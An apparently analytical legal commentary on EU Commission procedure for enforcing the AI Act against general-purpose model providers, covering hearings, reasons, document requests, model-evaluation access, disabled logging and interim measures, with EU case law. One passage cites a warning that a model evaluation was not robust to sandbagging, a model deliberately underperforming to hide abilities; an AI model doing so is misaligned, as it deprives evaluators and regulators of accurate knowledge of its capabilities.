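Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets out the right to good administration, binds the Commission in everything it does. It gives people and companies the right to be heard before the Commission takes any individual measure that would affect them adversely, and the right to see their file. It also requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions.

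The Charter ranks equally with the EU treaties and above the AI Act, so a developer could rely directly on its Article 41 if the Act's procedural rules left a gap. This is most useful for requests for measures, where the written rules are sparse.

In 2023, the Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, a status that gives certain large technology companies special duties. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* recounts that neither the Act nor its procedural rules required the Commission to send preliminary views before a designation. It sent ByteDance a letter with its views anyway, as a precaution, because Article 41 applied in any case. The Commission sent this letter only 10 days after ByteDance had submitted its arguments, and the two sides met again after the company replied.

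### The duty to give reasons

After the hearing, the Commission must give reasons for its decision, as both the EU treaties and Article 41 require. Under settled case law, the reasons must allow the company to understand why the Commission acted and allow the court to review whether it was entitled to act. In principle, the Commission cannot supply missing reasons for the first time in court.

The Commission can give adequate reasons for a mistaken finding. Suppose it writes that a framework breaches Article 55(1)(b) because it contains no safeguard against a particular biological risk, but the framework does contain one. The developer would challenge the facts rather than the adequacy of the reasons.

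The General Court (2026) enforced the duty to give reasons in *Meta Platforms v Commission* (T-1078/23). On 3 June it annulled the designation of Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the court found that the Commission's reasons did not allow Meta to understand why the service fell into the category in question, or the courts to review that classification. The court upheld the designation for Messenger, Meta's messaging service.

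Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) says that the judgment was the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation and that the court found no breach of Meta's rights of defence. The Commission can therefore hear a company properly and still lose because it explains its decision badly. The victory had little practical effect. *EU court partially sides with Meta* (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026) calls it largely procedural, since the Commission had removed Marketplace's status a year earlier.

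The judgment concerns another law, but the same duty to give reasons applies to every Commission decision. Article 18 probably requires slightly more, because "exact grounds" suggests precision that the general duty does not always require. No court has compared the two standards for AI models.

### When a faulty hearing leads to annulment

To win its case, a developer that was not properly heard must generally show that the outcome might have been different without the error. It must identify something it would have said or submitted that could have affected the decision, but it does not have to prove that the Commission would have changed its mind.

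ByteDance failed on a point of this kind. It had argued that TikTok, unlike its rivals, did not belong to an "ecosystem", a group of linked services that keeps users with one company. The Commission concluded in its decision that ByteDance did have one, and the General Court accepted that the Commission had not told the company this beforehand. But the court upheld the designation because the Commission's other grounds were enough to reject ByteDance's argument (Wolters Kluwer). ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises that court on the case, recommended that it dismiss the appeal, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*.

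The number of independent grounds in a decision therefore matters to a developer. Suppose the Commission criticises a framework for outdated tests, weak security and a missing category of risk, but never mentioned the security point beforehand. The developer will probably lose if the other two criticisms justify the requested measure by themselves, but has a good chance of winning if the Commission requested the measure only because of the security point.

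The General Court again ruled for the Commission on 14 October 2026, in *Technius v Commission* (T-134/24). The Commission had designated Technius's adult website, Stripchat, as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, a status for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Punto Informatico, Technius put its figure at 31.8 million, while the Commission put it at about 62 million because it considered that the company had artificially lowered its count by removing "bounce" visits, in which people leave almost at once. The court accepted the Commission's method.

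Technius also lost on the right to be heard. The court rejected its action, and the issues included that right, Article 41(2) of the Charter and the duty to give reasons, according to the official keywords reproduced by the University of Valencia's documentation centre in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). The Commission had by then dropped the designation, as Peers notes, but the court considered that Technius still had an interest in a ruling.

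The judgment helps the Commission less than it may seem. A designation depends mainly on one number, so a further hearing is unlikely to change the result if that number is clearly above the threshold. The adequacy of a safety framework depends on many assessments of tests, dangers and safeguards, so a developer can more plausibly claim that its answer would have changed one of them. The case may matter more directly to OpenAI as a search engine provider, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the same law in August 2026.

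Unlike a developer that challenges a faulty hearing, one that challenges a lack of reasons does not normally have to show that better reasons would have led to a different result. If neither the developer nor the judges can follow the Commission's reasoning, the court cannot tell whether the decision was right. A developer that receives a vague decision will therefore often do better to challenge the reasons than the hearing.

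### A letter that calls a framework "insufficiently rigorous"

The Commission might write to a developer saying only that the developer's safety framework is "insufficiently rigorous" and that the developer should strengthen it within a month. Whether this is lawful depends first on the type of letter.

The phrase is unhelpful but probably lawful in an invitation to a structured dialogue, because the AI Office has not yet required the developer to do anything. In an information request, it would be a poor statement of purpose, but the developer could still answer the questions.

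As a formal request for measures, the letter would almost certainly fail the requirement of exact grounds. "Insufficiently rigorous" could refer to outdated tests, a neglected type of risk or weak protection against theft, and a company would correct each of these differently. Neither the developer nor a judge could tell which power in Article 93 the Commission is using, or check whether the conditions for that power are met. The *Meta* judgment supports this conclusion, although it concerned the classification of an online service.

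The letter would be no better as preliminary findings before a fine, because the developer would have 50 pages to respond but would not know what to address.

An adequate letter would be more specific. The Commission might write that the model gave usable help with a particular step in making a biological weapon during an evaluation under Article 92, that the framework requires no safeguard at that level of ability, and that this raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. It would describe the safeguard it wanted, explain why the existing ones were not enough, and invite comments by a set date. The developer could then dispute the test, point to a safeguard the evaluators had missed, or propose another solution.

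The Commission has one good defence of a short letter, which is that courts read reasons in context and an authority may write briefly to a company that already knows the background. If the AI Office had spent three months sending the developer detailed criticisms of the same tests, the developer might understand "insufficiently rigorous" as a reference to those criticisms. The Commission would be safer if it mentioned those letters and said which criticisms it still maintained. It could not rely on internal discussions that the developer had never seen.

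The developer should present its evidence to the Commission rather than wait for the court. In the ByteDance case, the General Court refused to let the company use arguments and evidence against its designation that it had not first submitted to the Commission. That refusal rested on a specific provision of the Digital Markets Act, and Wolters Kluwer criticises it, so it may not apply to AI developers. Even if it does not, a developer that stays silent will find it harder to show that a proper hearing might have changed the outcome.

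The developer's best response would be to reply before the deadline, ask which duty it has allegedly breached and on what facts, request more time, and attach the test records that seem most relevant. If the Commission refused to explain, the exchange would be useful evidence in court. If the Commission replied with specific objections and allowed at least 10 more working days, it would have corrected most of the fault before taking any decision.

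## What evidence may the Commission collect, and what can the developer see?

A developer can answer the Commission's objections properly only if it knows what evidence they rest on. The Commission has wide powers to collect evidence by requesting documents and information from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act and by testing the model under Article 92. The developer's right to see that evidence is narrower, and the written rules grant it only in proceedings that may end in a fine.

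### Requests for documents

Article 91, in the European Commission's edition, does not require the Commission to show that it needs the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. Any additional information it requests must be "necessary" for assessing whether the provider complies. A safety team's emails, or minutes of the meeting where managers decided to release a model, would normally have to meet that test. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it explains why it needs the information for its own tasks.

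Article 78, the Act's general rule on confidentiality, uses stricter wording: authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises this threshold as disproportionately high for regulators and notes that the Act does not define it. The threshold may be lower in practice, because EU judges have so far interpreted similar wording in competition law leniently.

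The leading case concerns Meta. In 2019 the Commission was investigating how the company used data and ran Facebook Marketplace. It first asked for internal documents by category but received only a handful, according to the slides *T-451/20* (Alessi, 2026). It then switched to search terms and, after months of negotiation, cut the number of employees whose files Meta had to search from 58 to three. The final orders of May 2020 were still broad. *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (Irish Times, 2023) lists "big question", "for free" and "shut down" among the search terms, and reports that Meta risked a daily fine of €8 million if it refused. Meta went to court, but handed over almost a million documents in the meantime.

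Meta argued that such common phrases would inevitably catch a lot of irrelevant material. The General Court dismissed both of its actions (T-451/20 and T-452/20) on 24 May 2023. Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by Meta Platforms Ireland (Facebook group) against a Commission* (2023). A request met the necessity test if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether an infringement had occurred. Alessi explains that the Commission did not have to justify each search term separately, and that the court reviewed only the terms Meta had specifically contested.

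Meta did win some protection for its employees' privacy. While the case was pending, the President of the General Court ordered a separate procedure, a virtual data room, for documents that contained sensitive personal information and had nothing to do with Meta's business. The Commission set it up and later wrote it into its decisions.

Meta appealed, arguing among other things that the General Court had allowed document requests without the safeguards that companies have when inspectors visit their offices, according to the grounds published on EUR-Lex. *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands* (Crofts, 2025) reports that the company accused investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish" at the hearing in November 2025. In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos proposed dismissing the appeals. He considered that judges cannot assess necessity by purely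 quantitative criteria and that the Commission has some discretion in choosing its investigative techniques, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion does not bind the court.

An AI developer would do better to challenge particular items in a Commission request than its overall size. If the Commission asked for every message in which a safety researcher used the word "dangerous", a complaint about the number of results would probably fail. The developer could instead show that the word mostly caught messages about, say, laboratory chemicals or road traffic, and propose a narrower term.

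A provider could also argue that "strictly necessary" in Article 78 of the AI Act requires closer review than "necessary" in competition law. The wording supports this, but a court might answer that Article 78 mainly protects confidentiality and does not change the test in Article 91.

Two limits from competition law probably also apply, since they stem from general principles of EU law rather than from the competition rules. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, although the company must supply facts and existing documents. The Commission also may not demand a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence. The Court has limited this protection to lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area and has refused it to in-house lawyers, so the Commission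 may be able to demand the advice a Californian developer received from its American law firm.

### When the AI Office may test a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, whether for compliance or for systemic risk. The European Commission's edition of Article 92 requires consultation but not consent, so the member states cannot veto an evaluation. However, the EU courts usually treat a compulsory consultation as an essential procedural requirement and annul decisions taken without it.

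The AI Office can open a compliance evaluation only if the information that the Commission obtained under Article 91 has a gap. The October 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily. A gap in the replies to those requests could be grounds for an evaluation, whereas a gap in the voluntary disclosures would not have been enough.

The Commission does not need such a gap to evaluate a model for systemic risk. The evaluation may follow an alert from the scientific panel, which under Article 90 must have reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" and give its reasons. A developer could challenge a badly reasoned alert but would gain little, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as one example of what can lead to an evaluation.

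If the Commission wants access to the model, its request must state the purpose "and reasons", whereas Article 91 asks only for the purpose. Article 2 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation then requires a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers;
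- "internal access" and source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while evaluators interact with the model;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This list is not exhaustive. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, and the provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

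### Is deep access a last resort?

When the Commission consulted on the draft in spring 2026, CCIA Europe called the access "unlimited" and disproportionate. It noted that Article 92 refers to APIs "or further appropriate technical means", and argued that an API should be the preferred method because deeper access exposes extremely sensitive trade secrets. It wanted the regulation to state that any model access is a last resort for cases where documents are not enough. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land (2026), objected that staff-level access creates "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". A company that lets few employees access its weights would have to give the Commission less access than a company with lax controls.

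Uuk (2026) argues for deep access in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. Someone who tests a model through an API sees only its inputs and outputs. Uuk cites the evaluation group METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and if a model can hide an ability this way, its answers alone will not reveal it. Uuk also wanted evaluators to receive a version of the model without its safety measures, so that they could measure its underlying capabilities.

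The legal text supports CCIA Europe only in part. In a compliance case, the Commission must try to get the information it needs from documents before it tests the model. Article 92 does not require that order in a systemic-risk inquiry, and it does not give API access priority over access to the weights. The final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a milder version of the "necessary and proportionate" that AI & Partners had proposed. It does not mention versions without safeguards, but its reference to all necessary "elements" of the model probably covers them.

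The general principle of proportionality fills some of the gap. API access is enough to test whether the public version of a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so a demand for the weights would be hard to defend. The weights become relevant if the Commission wants to know whether a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen copy. A developer that wants to resist deep access should therefore ask what the Commission is trying to find out, and show that a less intrusive test would be enough.

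The developer should also ask where the evaluators will work. The regulation provides for access to the weights but does not expressly require a copy to leave the developer's servers. A second copy could also be stolen, so the developer could reasonably insist that evaluators use its own machines. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect the data they obtain and to delete it once they no longer need it.

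### What the developer can see before a fine

Article 8 of the Procedural Regulation governs access to the file, which is the set of documents the Commission has assembled in the case. The developer has no access until it receives preliminary findings. After that, the extent of access depends on who is viewing the file.

| Material | The developer's own staff | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
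|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | Yes, without business secrets and other confidential information | Yes, normally in full |
| Other documents on the file | Only if the Commission releases a non-confidential version | Yes, normally in full |
| Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and other authorities | No | No |

The outside advisers must not be the developer's employees, and the Commission must know their names in advance. They may not pass on what they read, even to their client. If one of them takes a job with the developer or another company in the same markets within three years after the investigation, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if disclosure would do more harm to the company that supplied it than good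 to the defence. It can also give access to redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or work.

These limits could matter a good deal in a dispute about a safety framework. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art, and the Commission might use rival developers' answers to its information requests as evidence of what that is. The accused developer's outside expert could read those answers in full but could not ask the developer's engineers whether a rival's test would work on their model, because that would reveal the answers' content. The advisers have one week after receiving access to request a version they can share or ask the Commission to admit more people. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, if the extra access is indispensable for the right to be heard.

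Article 9 protects the confidential information of companies whose documents are in the file, including the developer. The Commission can require them to mark confidential information, justify each claim and provide a redacted version, and may treat unmarked material as non-confidential. If it rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. CCIA Europe considered a week too short when the Commission disputes many documents at once and asked for extensions, but the final text kept the one-week deadline.

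It is unclear whether the records of a model evaluation count as internal documents or as evidence the developer can see. When the AI Office tests a model itself, its staff write the prompts and save the answers, and the Commission could call all of this internal. It could try to do the same with a report by experts from the scientific panel. The better view is that notes of discussions are internal and test results are evidence. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases takes this approach to outside studies, since it lets companies see the results, the terms of reference and the methodology. The notice does not cover the AI Act, but the Commission would find it awkward to defend a more secretive practice here.

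Settled case law also protects the developer when the Commission fails to disclose documents. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), the Court of Justice distinguished documents used against a company from documents that might have helped it. If the Commission relies on an undisclosed document, the court disregards it and asks whether the remaining evidence supports the finding. If the Commission withholds a helpful document, the company need only show that it could have used the document in its defence. A test run in which the model refused every dangerous request would be helpful in this sense, but the developer can make this argument only if it knows the run took place.

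### When the Commission only requests measures

The Procedural Regulation's rules on access to the file cover fine proceedings. A developer that is only asked to add safeguards or withdraw a model receives no preliminary findings, so Article 8 of that regulation gives it no access to the file. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, refers to Article 18 of the market surveillance law, which guarantees a hearing and a statement of the exact grounds but does not mention a file.

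The developer can still rely on its right to see its file under Article 41 of the Charter. This right is not limited to cases about fines, but it is subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. The European Commission cites the right in the recitals of the Procedural Regulation.

In *Ispas* (2017), a case on Romanian tax law, the Court of Justice held that the rights of defence entitle a person to obtain, on request, the information and documents that an authority considered in making its decision, unless a public interest justifies a restriction. The authority does not have to hand over the whole file on its own initiative. If the Court applied the same rule to a Commission request for measures, a developer that asked could claim the evaluation report, the results and anything else the Commission had considered.

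The Commission would probably object that some of the documents contain a rival's secrets or dangerous information about weapons. It could solve this by showing them to outside lawyers and experts, under an arrangement like the one in Article 8. The Act does not prevent it from doing this voluntarily, and offering to do so would make a complaint about secrecy much weaker.

Without such an offer, the developer might refuse a requested measure because it had not seen the evidence, and then face a fine for refusing. It would get access to the file under Article 8 only after the Commission issued preliminary findings. The developer could then argue that the original request was unlawful, but it would already have taken a considerable risk by refusing.

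### Tests that leave no log

Developers normally log what users do with their models. Article 2(3) of the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The March draft said "disable and remove", according to PPC Land, but the final version dropped "and remove".

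Uuk supports it because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt its model to pass them. The concern is reasonable because evaluators often reuse good questions. A developer with a full record could train its next model on those questions, and evaluators would then learn little from a pass.

CCIA Europe replied that logs are a security measure. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity, and a provider that cannot see who is using its most sensitive systems may miss an intruder. Other regulators may also require the logs. The association suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments as alternatives.

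The rule also creates a problem of proof. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording, settings or available tools can alter a result. Without a log, the developer may be unable to prove what the evaluators asked, which version of the model they tested or how many attempts they made before it produced something dangerous. Only the Commission would then have a complete record, and the Procedural Regulation does not explicitly require it to keep one.

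A developer could rely on the words "to the extent necessary" to propose a less drastic measure. The developer might keep security logs of who connected and when, without the content of the conversations. The full record could go to the Commission or an independent custodian, which would release it to the developer's outside experts after the tests. This would preserve the evidence while preventing the developer from adapting its model during the evaluation. If the Commission refused without giving reasons, that would help the developer later.

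### Objecting to the evaluators

The choice of outside experts matters more to a developer that cannot watch them run the test. The developer can object to them through the reasoned observations allowed by Article 3(5) of the Procedural Regulation. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests. Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring such declarations, and had asked for public ones covering three years.

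The right to object is weak. The regulation does not say that the Commission must answer an objection or pause the evaluation. It also does not expressly require the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are, although the provider needs to know this to object. The Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, which few providers could prove from outside. The clause on ending appointments also cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, Article 3(4) instead of Article 3(5).

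A court would probably apply an easier test. In *August Wolff* (2019), a case about the EU review of a high-strength hormone cream, the Court of Justice held that a company needs to show only a legitimate doubt about the impartiality of someone involved in the assessment, provided nothing dispels that doubt. It does not have to prove bias. The person in that case worked for a national authority that was in litigation with the company over the same product. An evaluator who had recently advised a direct competitor might raise a similar doubt, so a developer should object at once and keep a copy of the letter.

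CCIA Europe also wanted to stop any one expert from evaluating several competing providers, because secrets could leak from one provider to another. The final regulation does not forbid this practice. Few people can do this work, so a ban might have left the Commission without evaluators.

### UPS and Qualcomm

No EU court has ruled on how much of an AI evaluation the Commission must disclose. The closest precedents are two competition cases that the Commission lost.

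In January 2013 the Commission blocked the American parcel company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT Express. It relied partly on an econometric model, a statistical estimate of how prices would change if there were fewer competitors. The Commission had discussed earlier versions with UPS, but it then changed how the model treated a key variable. It completed the final version more than two months before the decision and never showed it to UPS. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in *Commission v UPS* (C-265/17 P) in January 2019.

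The Court held that the Commission must disclose such a model and hear the company on it, because the choice of method affects the result. The need for speed in merger cases did not justify withholding it. UPS only had to show that it would have had even a slight chance of defending itself better with the final model, not that the decision would have been different.

In 2018, the Commission fined Qualcomm about €997 million for paying Apple to use only Qualcomm chips in certain devices. The General Court annulled the whole decision in June 2022 (*Qualcomm v Commission*, T-235/18), partly for errors in the economic analysis and partly for procedural faults. One fault was that the Commission had no proper notes of some of its meetings and calls with other companies about the case, so Qualcomm could not tell whether anything said in them would have helped it.

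The Commission originally accused Qualcomm of abuse in the markets for two types of chip, but its final decision kept only one of the accusations. It also did not let Qualcomm comment on how this affected an economic calculation that had covered both markets. The change altered the basis of the evidence for the remaining accusation, even though dropping an accusation usually helps a company.

The duty to hear a company on the evidence is a general principle, so *UPS* should apply to AI tests fairly easily. The duty to record interviews is harder to extend because it rests on specific provisions of competition law that have no equivalent in the AI Act. A developer would have to derive it from the right to good administration. That argument is reasonable for a call in which an outside researcher or a business customer describes a dangerous flaw, and stronger for a model test where the Commission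 has prevented the only other record from being kept.

### An undisclosed benchmark, prompt set or scoring rule

Suppose the AI Office tests a model with 200 prompts about biological weapons. The model gives full help in 20 cases, partial help in 60 and none in 120. The failure rate is 10% if only full help counts as a failure and 40% if partial help also counts, so whether the model looks moderately or extremely risky depends only on the scoring rule.

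If the Commission discussed the 10% figure with the developer and then used the 40% figure in its decision, the case would closely resemble *UPS*. Had the Commission raised the 40% figure, the developer could have argued that much of the "partial help" was available in any textbook. If the finding depended on that figure, the developer would have a good chance of getting it annulled. A scoring rule that the Commission never explained would raise the same problem and might also breach the duty to give reasons. The Commission lost the *Meta* gatekeeper case in June 2026 for breaching that duty.

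Access to the prompts themselves is a harder question. A developer needs them to check whether a question was ambiguous, or whether the evaluators used a trick that no ordinary user would find. The Commission has good reason not to release them widely, because a developer could train on them and some could help a criminal. In fine proceedings, the developer's outside technical experts are the natural choice to examine them. If the Commission refused even that, it should at least provide a description of the method and a representative sample. Whether a court would accept a sample is uncertain, and would probably depend on how heavily the finding relied on the undisclosed prompts.

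A developer cannot judge whether a score of 40% on a secret benchmark is alarming without knowing how human experts or other models perform on the same test. The Commission would have to disclose those results if it relied on them, perhaps with the names of rival companies removed.

The developer also needs to know the date of the test and the exact version of the model. In the *Meta* judgment, according to PwC, the General Court faulted the Commission for relying solely on data from the three years before the designation and ignoring changes made at the end of July 2023. A developer that added a filter after the evaluation could make a similar argument, but it would need the prompts to show convincingly that the filter stopped the dangerous answers.

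*Qualcomm* is relevant if the Commission changes the scope of its case. For example, the preliminary findings might criticise a model for both biological and cyber risks based on one combined score. If the Commission later drops the biological part, it should recalculate the score for cyber risks alone instead of citing the combined score in its decision. It should also let the developer comment on the new figure, even though the accusation is now narrower.

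## Can the Commission restrict a model first and hear the developer afterwards?

In an emergency, the Commission can probably restrict a model before hearing the developer, provided that it hears the developer soon afterwards and then reconsiders. It could request a restriction under Article 93 of the AI Act, and the Act clearly allows it to postpone the hearing because the matter is urgent. It could also order interim measures (urgent orders before any final finding) under Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation, but its power to do so against a model is disputed, and the objection is serious enough that a court might annul such an order.

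### Postponing the hearing

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the protections in Article 18 of the market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under Article 18(3), an authority may skip the usual hearing only if urgency makes it "not possible" to hold one. The urgency must come from health or safety requirements, or from another public interest that the relevant law protects. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, so an emergency need not involve physical danger.

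Once it has acted, the authority must hear the company "as soon as possible" and review the measure "promptly". Article 18 sets no deadline in days for either. For example, if a phone charger is catching fire, a national authority can ban its sale immediately, hear the manufacturer the following week, and then confirm or lift the ban.

The exception changes only the timing of the hearing. The Commission still needs a ground under Article 93 for the measure and must state the exact grounds when it acts. It also cannot fine a developer before hearing it, because Article 101(2) has no exception for urgency.

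"Not possible" is a strict test. If the Commission could safely wait three days, it should give the developer three days to respond. A hearing that short would not meet the normal minimum of 10 working days, so the Commission would still have to hold a full one later, but it would be in a much better position than if it had not heard the developer at all. The Commission set a similarly short deadline under the Digital Services Act. On 22 April 2024, it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and it gave the company until 24 April to respond. TikTok suspended the programme itself on 24 April, so the Commission did not have to order the suspension.

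The EU courts have accepted postponed hearings in other fields. In *Dokter* (2006), a Dutch case about the slaughter of animals during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, the Court of Justice held that protecting public health can justify acting before hearing the owners, if they can put their case effectively afterwards. In *France v People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2011), the Court held that an authority may freeze a group's funds without warning, since the group could otherwise move the money, but must normally disclose its evidence and hear the group before deciding to keep them frozen. By the same logic, the Commission could block a model before hearing the developer, but would have to hold a hearing before extending the block. This is an inference, since neither case concerned a commercial product like an AI model.

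### What Article 5(3) allows

The European Commission's Procedural Regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission order interim measures against a model provider on three conditions:

- it has not yet opened proceedings for a fine;
- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
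- it has made a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

The measures may include keeping a model off the market and, presumably, milder steps such as switching off one function or limiting access to vetted customers.

Article 5(3) does not specify how long an order may last, whether it can be renewed, or when the Commission must hear the provider. It also does not require the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. Read alone, it would allow a "temporary" order with no end date and no later investigation.

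Higher-ranking law fills some of these gaps. Article 18 covers any "measure, decision or order", which is broad enough to include interim ones, and an implementing regulation cannot take away a right that the Act grants. The developer could therefore probably insist on a prompt hearing and review. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), supports this by describing the rights in Article 18 as a safeguard where providers need more than the Act's other procedural rights. The permitted length of the order is harder to settle. A court could hold that an order without an end date is disproportionate, but the text sets no time limit for it to apply.

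The timing condition is strange, because the Commission loses the power once it opens proceedings for a fine. In his comments on the draft, Uuk called this an arbitrary constraint that could leave the public exposed during a long investigation. He asked the Commission to remove it and to confirm that interim measures can also apply to models already on the market, but the final text does neither. If the Commission opened the formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported it was preparing, then on a literal reading it could no longer use Article 5(3) against either company for the conduct under investigation. It would have to rely on Article 93, which remains available throughout.

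Interim measures are also difficult to enforce. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a requested measure but does not mention interim orders. The Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement, and would no doubt treat disobeying the order as making that infringement worse. It probably could not add penalties for each day the developer disobeyed, because the Act mentions "periodic penalty payments" but, as Uuk points out, gives no grounds or procedure for them.

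### Does the AI Act contain such a power?

The Commission has only the powers that the EU treaties and the legislature give it. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law can empower the Commission to adopt implementing acts where the law needs uniform conditions of application. The Court of Justice explained in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014) that the Commission may use an implementing act to spell out a law in more detail, but not to amend or supplement it, even on minor points.

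The Procedural Regulation rests on two such empowerments. Article 92(6) covers "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluating models. Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market fits neither well. It is not part of an evaluation, and it comes before the proceedings for a fine. It also burdens the provider, the party that procedural safeguards protect. The Commission does not need such an order to make a later fine effective, since it can fine a company whether or not the model was on sale in the meantime.

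The trade association CCIA Europe made this objection in April 2026 in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance law grant such powers only over AI systems, and that blocking a model could disrupt the many applications other companies have built on it. It wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3). Failing that, it asked for the rights in Article 18(3) and for a requirement of evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

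The Commission did not take up any of this. The March draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, is worded much like the final version. The recitals of the final regulation do not explain why the Commission needs interim measures or where its power to impose them comes from. They record that the regulation accords with the opinion of the committee through which the member states control the Commission's implementing acts, but the committee's approval cannot replace a missing legal basis. The Commission also leaves out interim measures when it lists the powers it would gain in August 2026, in AI Act Service Desk's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That page is only a short summary, so the omission is weak evidence.

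Uuk, writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, supports Article 5(3) on policy grounds. He notes that failures in a model can spread rapidly to the companies and people that use it, and he relies on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act against a serious risk before the science is certain. These are good reasons for the Commission to have the power, but they do not show that it does, because the precautionary principle governs how an authority uses its powers and does not create new ones.

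The Commission has a better argument in Article 93(1)(c), which already covers restrictions. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes an urgent, temporary use of that existing power. But Article 93, unlike Articles 92 and 101, does not empower the Commission to adopt implementing rules. The argument also depends on the broad reading of point (c). If the Commission can restrict a model only on the grounds in points (a) and (b), Article 5(3) would allow restrictions that the Act does not.

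An old competition case helps the Commission somewhat. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end an infringement could otherwise become useless, because the final decision might come too late. It required that the measures be urgent and temporary and that the Commission respect the company's usual procedural rights.

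In *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order because the Commission could not have imposed the same obligation in its final decision. By the same reasoning, Article 101 cannot be the legal basis for temporarily banning an AI model, because proceedings under it can end only in a fine. A temporary ban would have to anticipate a restriction under Article 93(1)(c), and would be lawful only if that restriction would be.

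### How other EU laws grant the power

Since *Camera Care*, the legislature has usually written interim measures into the law itself, as in Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 (the main regulation on enforcing EU competition law), Article 70 of the Digital Services Act and Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act. All three require a prima facie finding of infringement, as Article 5(3) does, but otherwise differ from it considerably.

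| Provision | Damage at risk | Proceedings | Duration | Prior hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | Must be open | Fixed period, renewable | Required by the same regulation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Serious damage to users | Must be open | Fixed period, renewable | Required only by the Charter |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 24 | Serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users | Must be open | Fixed period, renewable | Required by the same act |
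| Procedural Regulation, Article 5(3) | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | Must not be open yet | Not specified | Required only by Article 94 of the AI Act and the Charter, with an exception for urgency |

In Article 5(3), the Commission gave itself a looser power over AI models than the legislature has ever given it over online platforms. That does not make the provision unlawful, but does make it hard to describe as a mere procedural detail.

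The legislature also expressly granted urgent powers elsewhere in the AI Act. Article 79 allows national authorities to take provisional measures against AI systems that present a risk. For most systems that companies build on their own models, the new Article 75a, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to prevent a system from being made available. If a chatbot itself broke the rules for AI systems, the AI Office could therefore keep it offline in the EU on a much clearer legal basis than Article 5(3), but the developer could still sell access to the underlying model.

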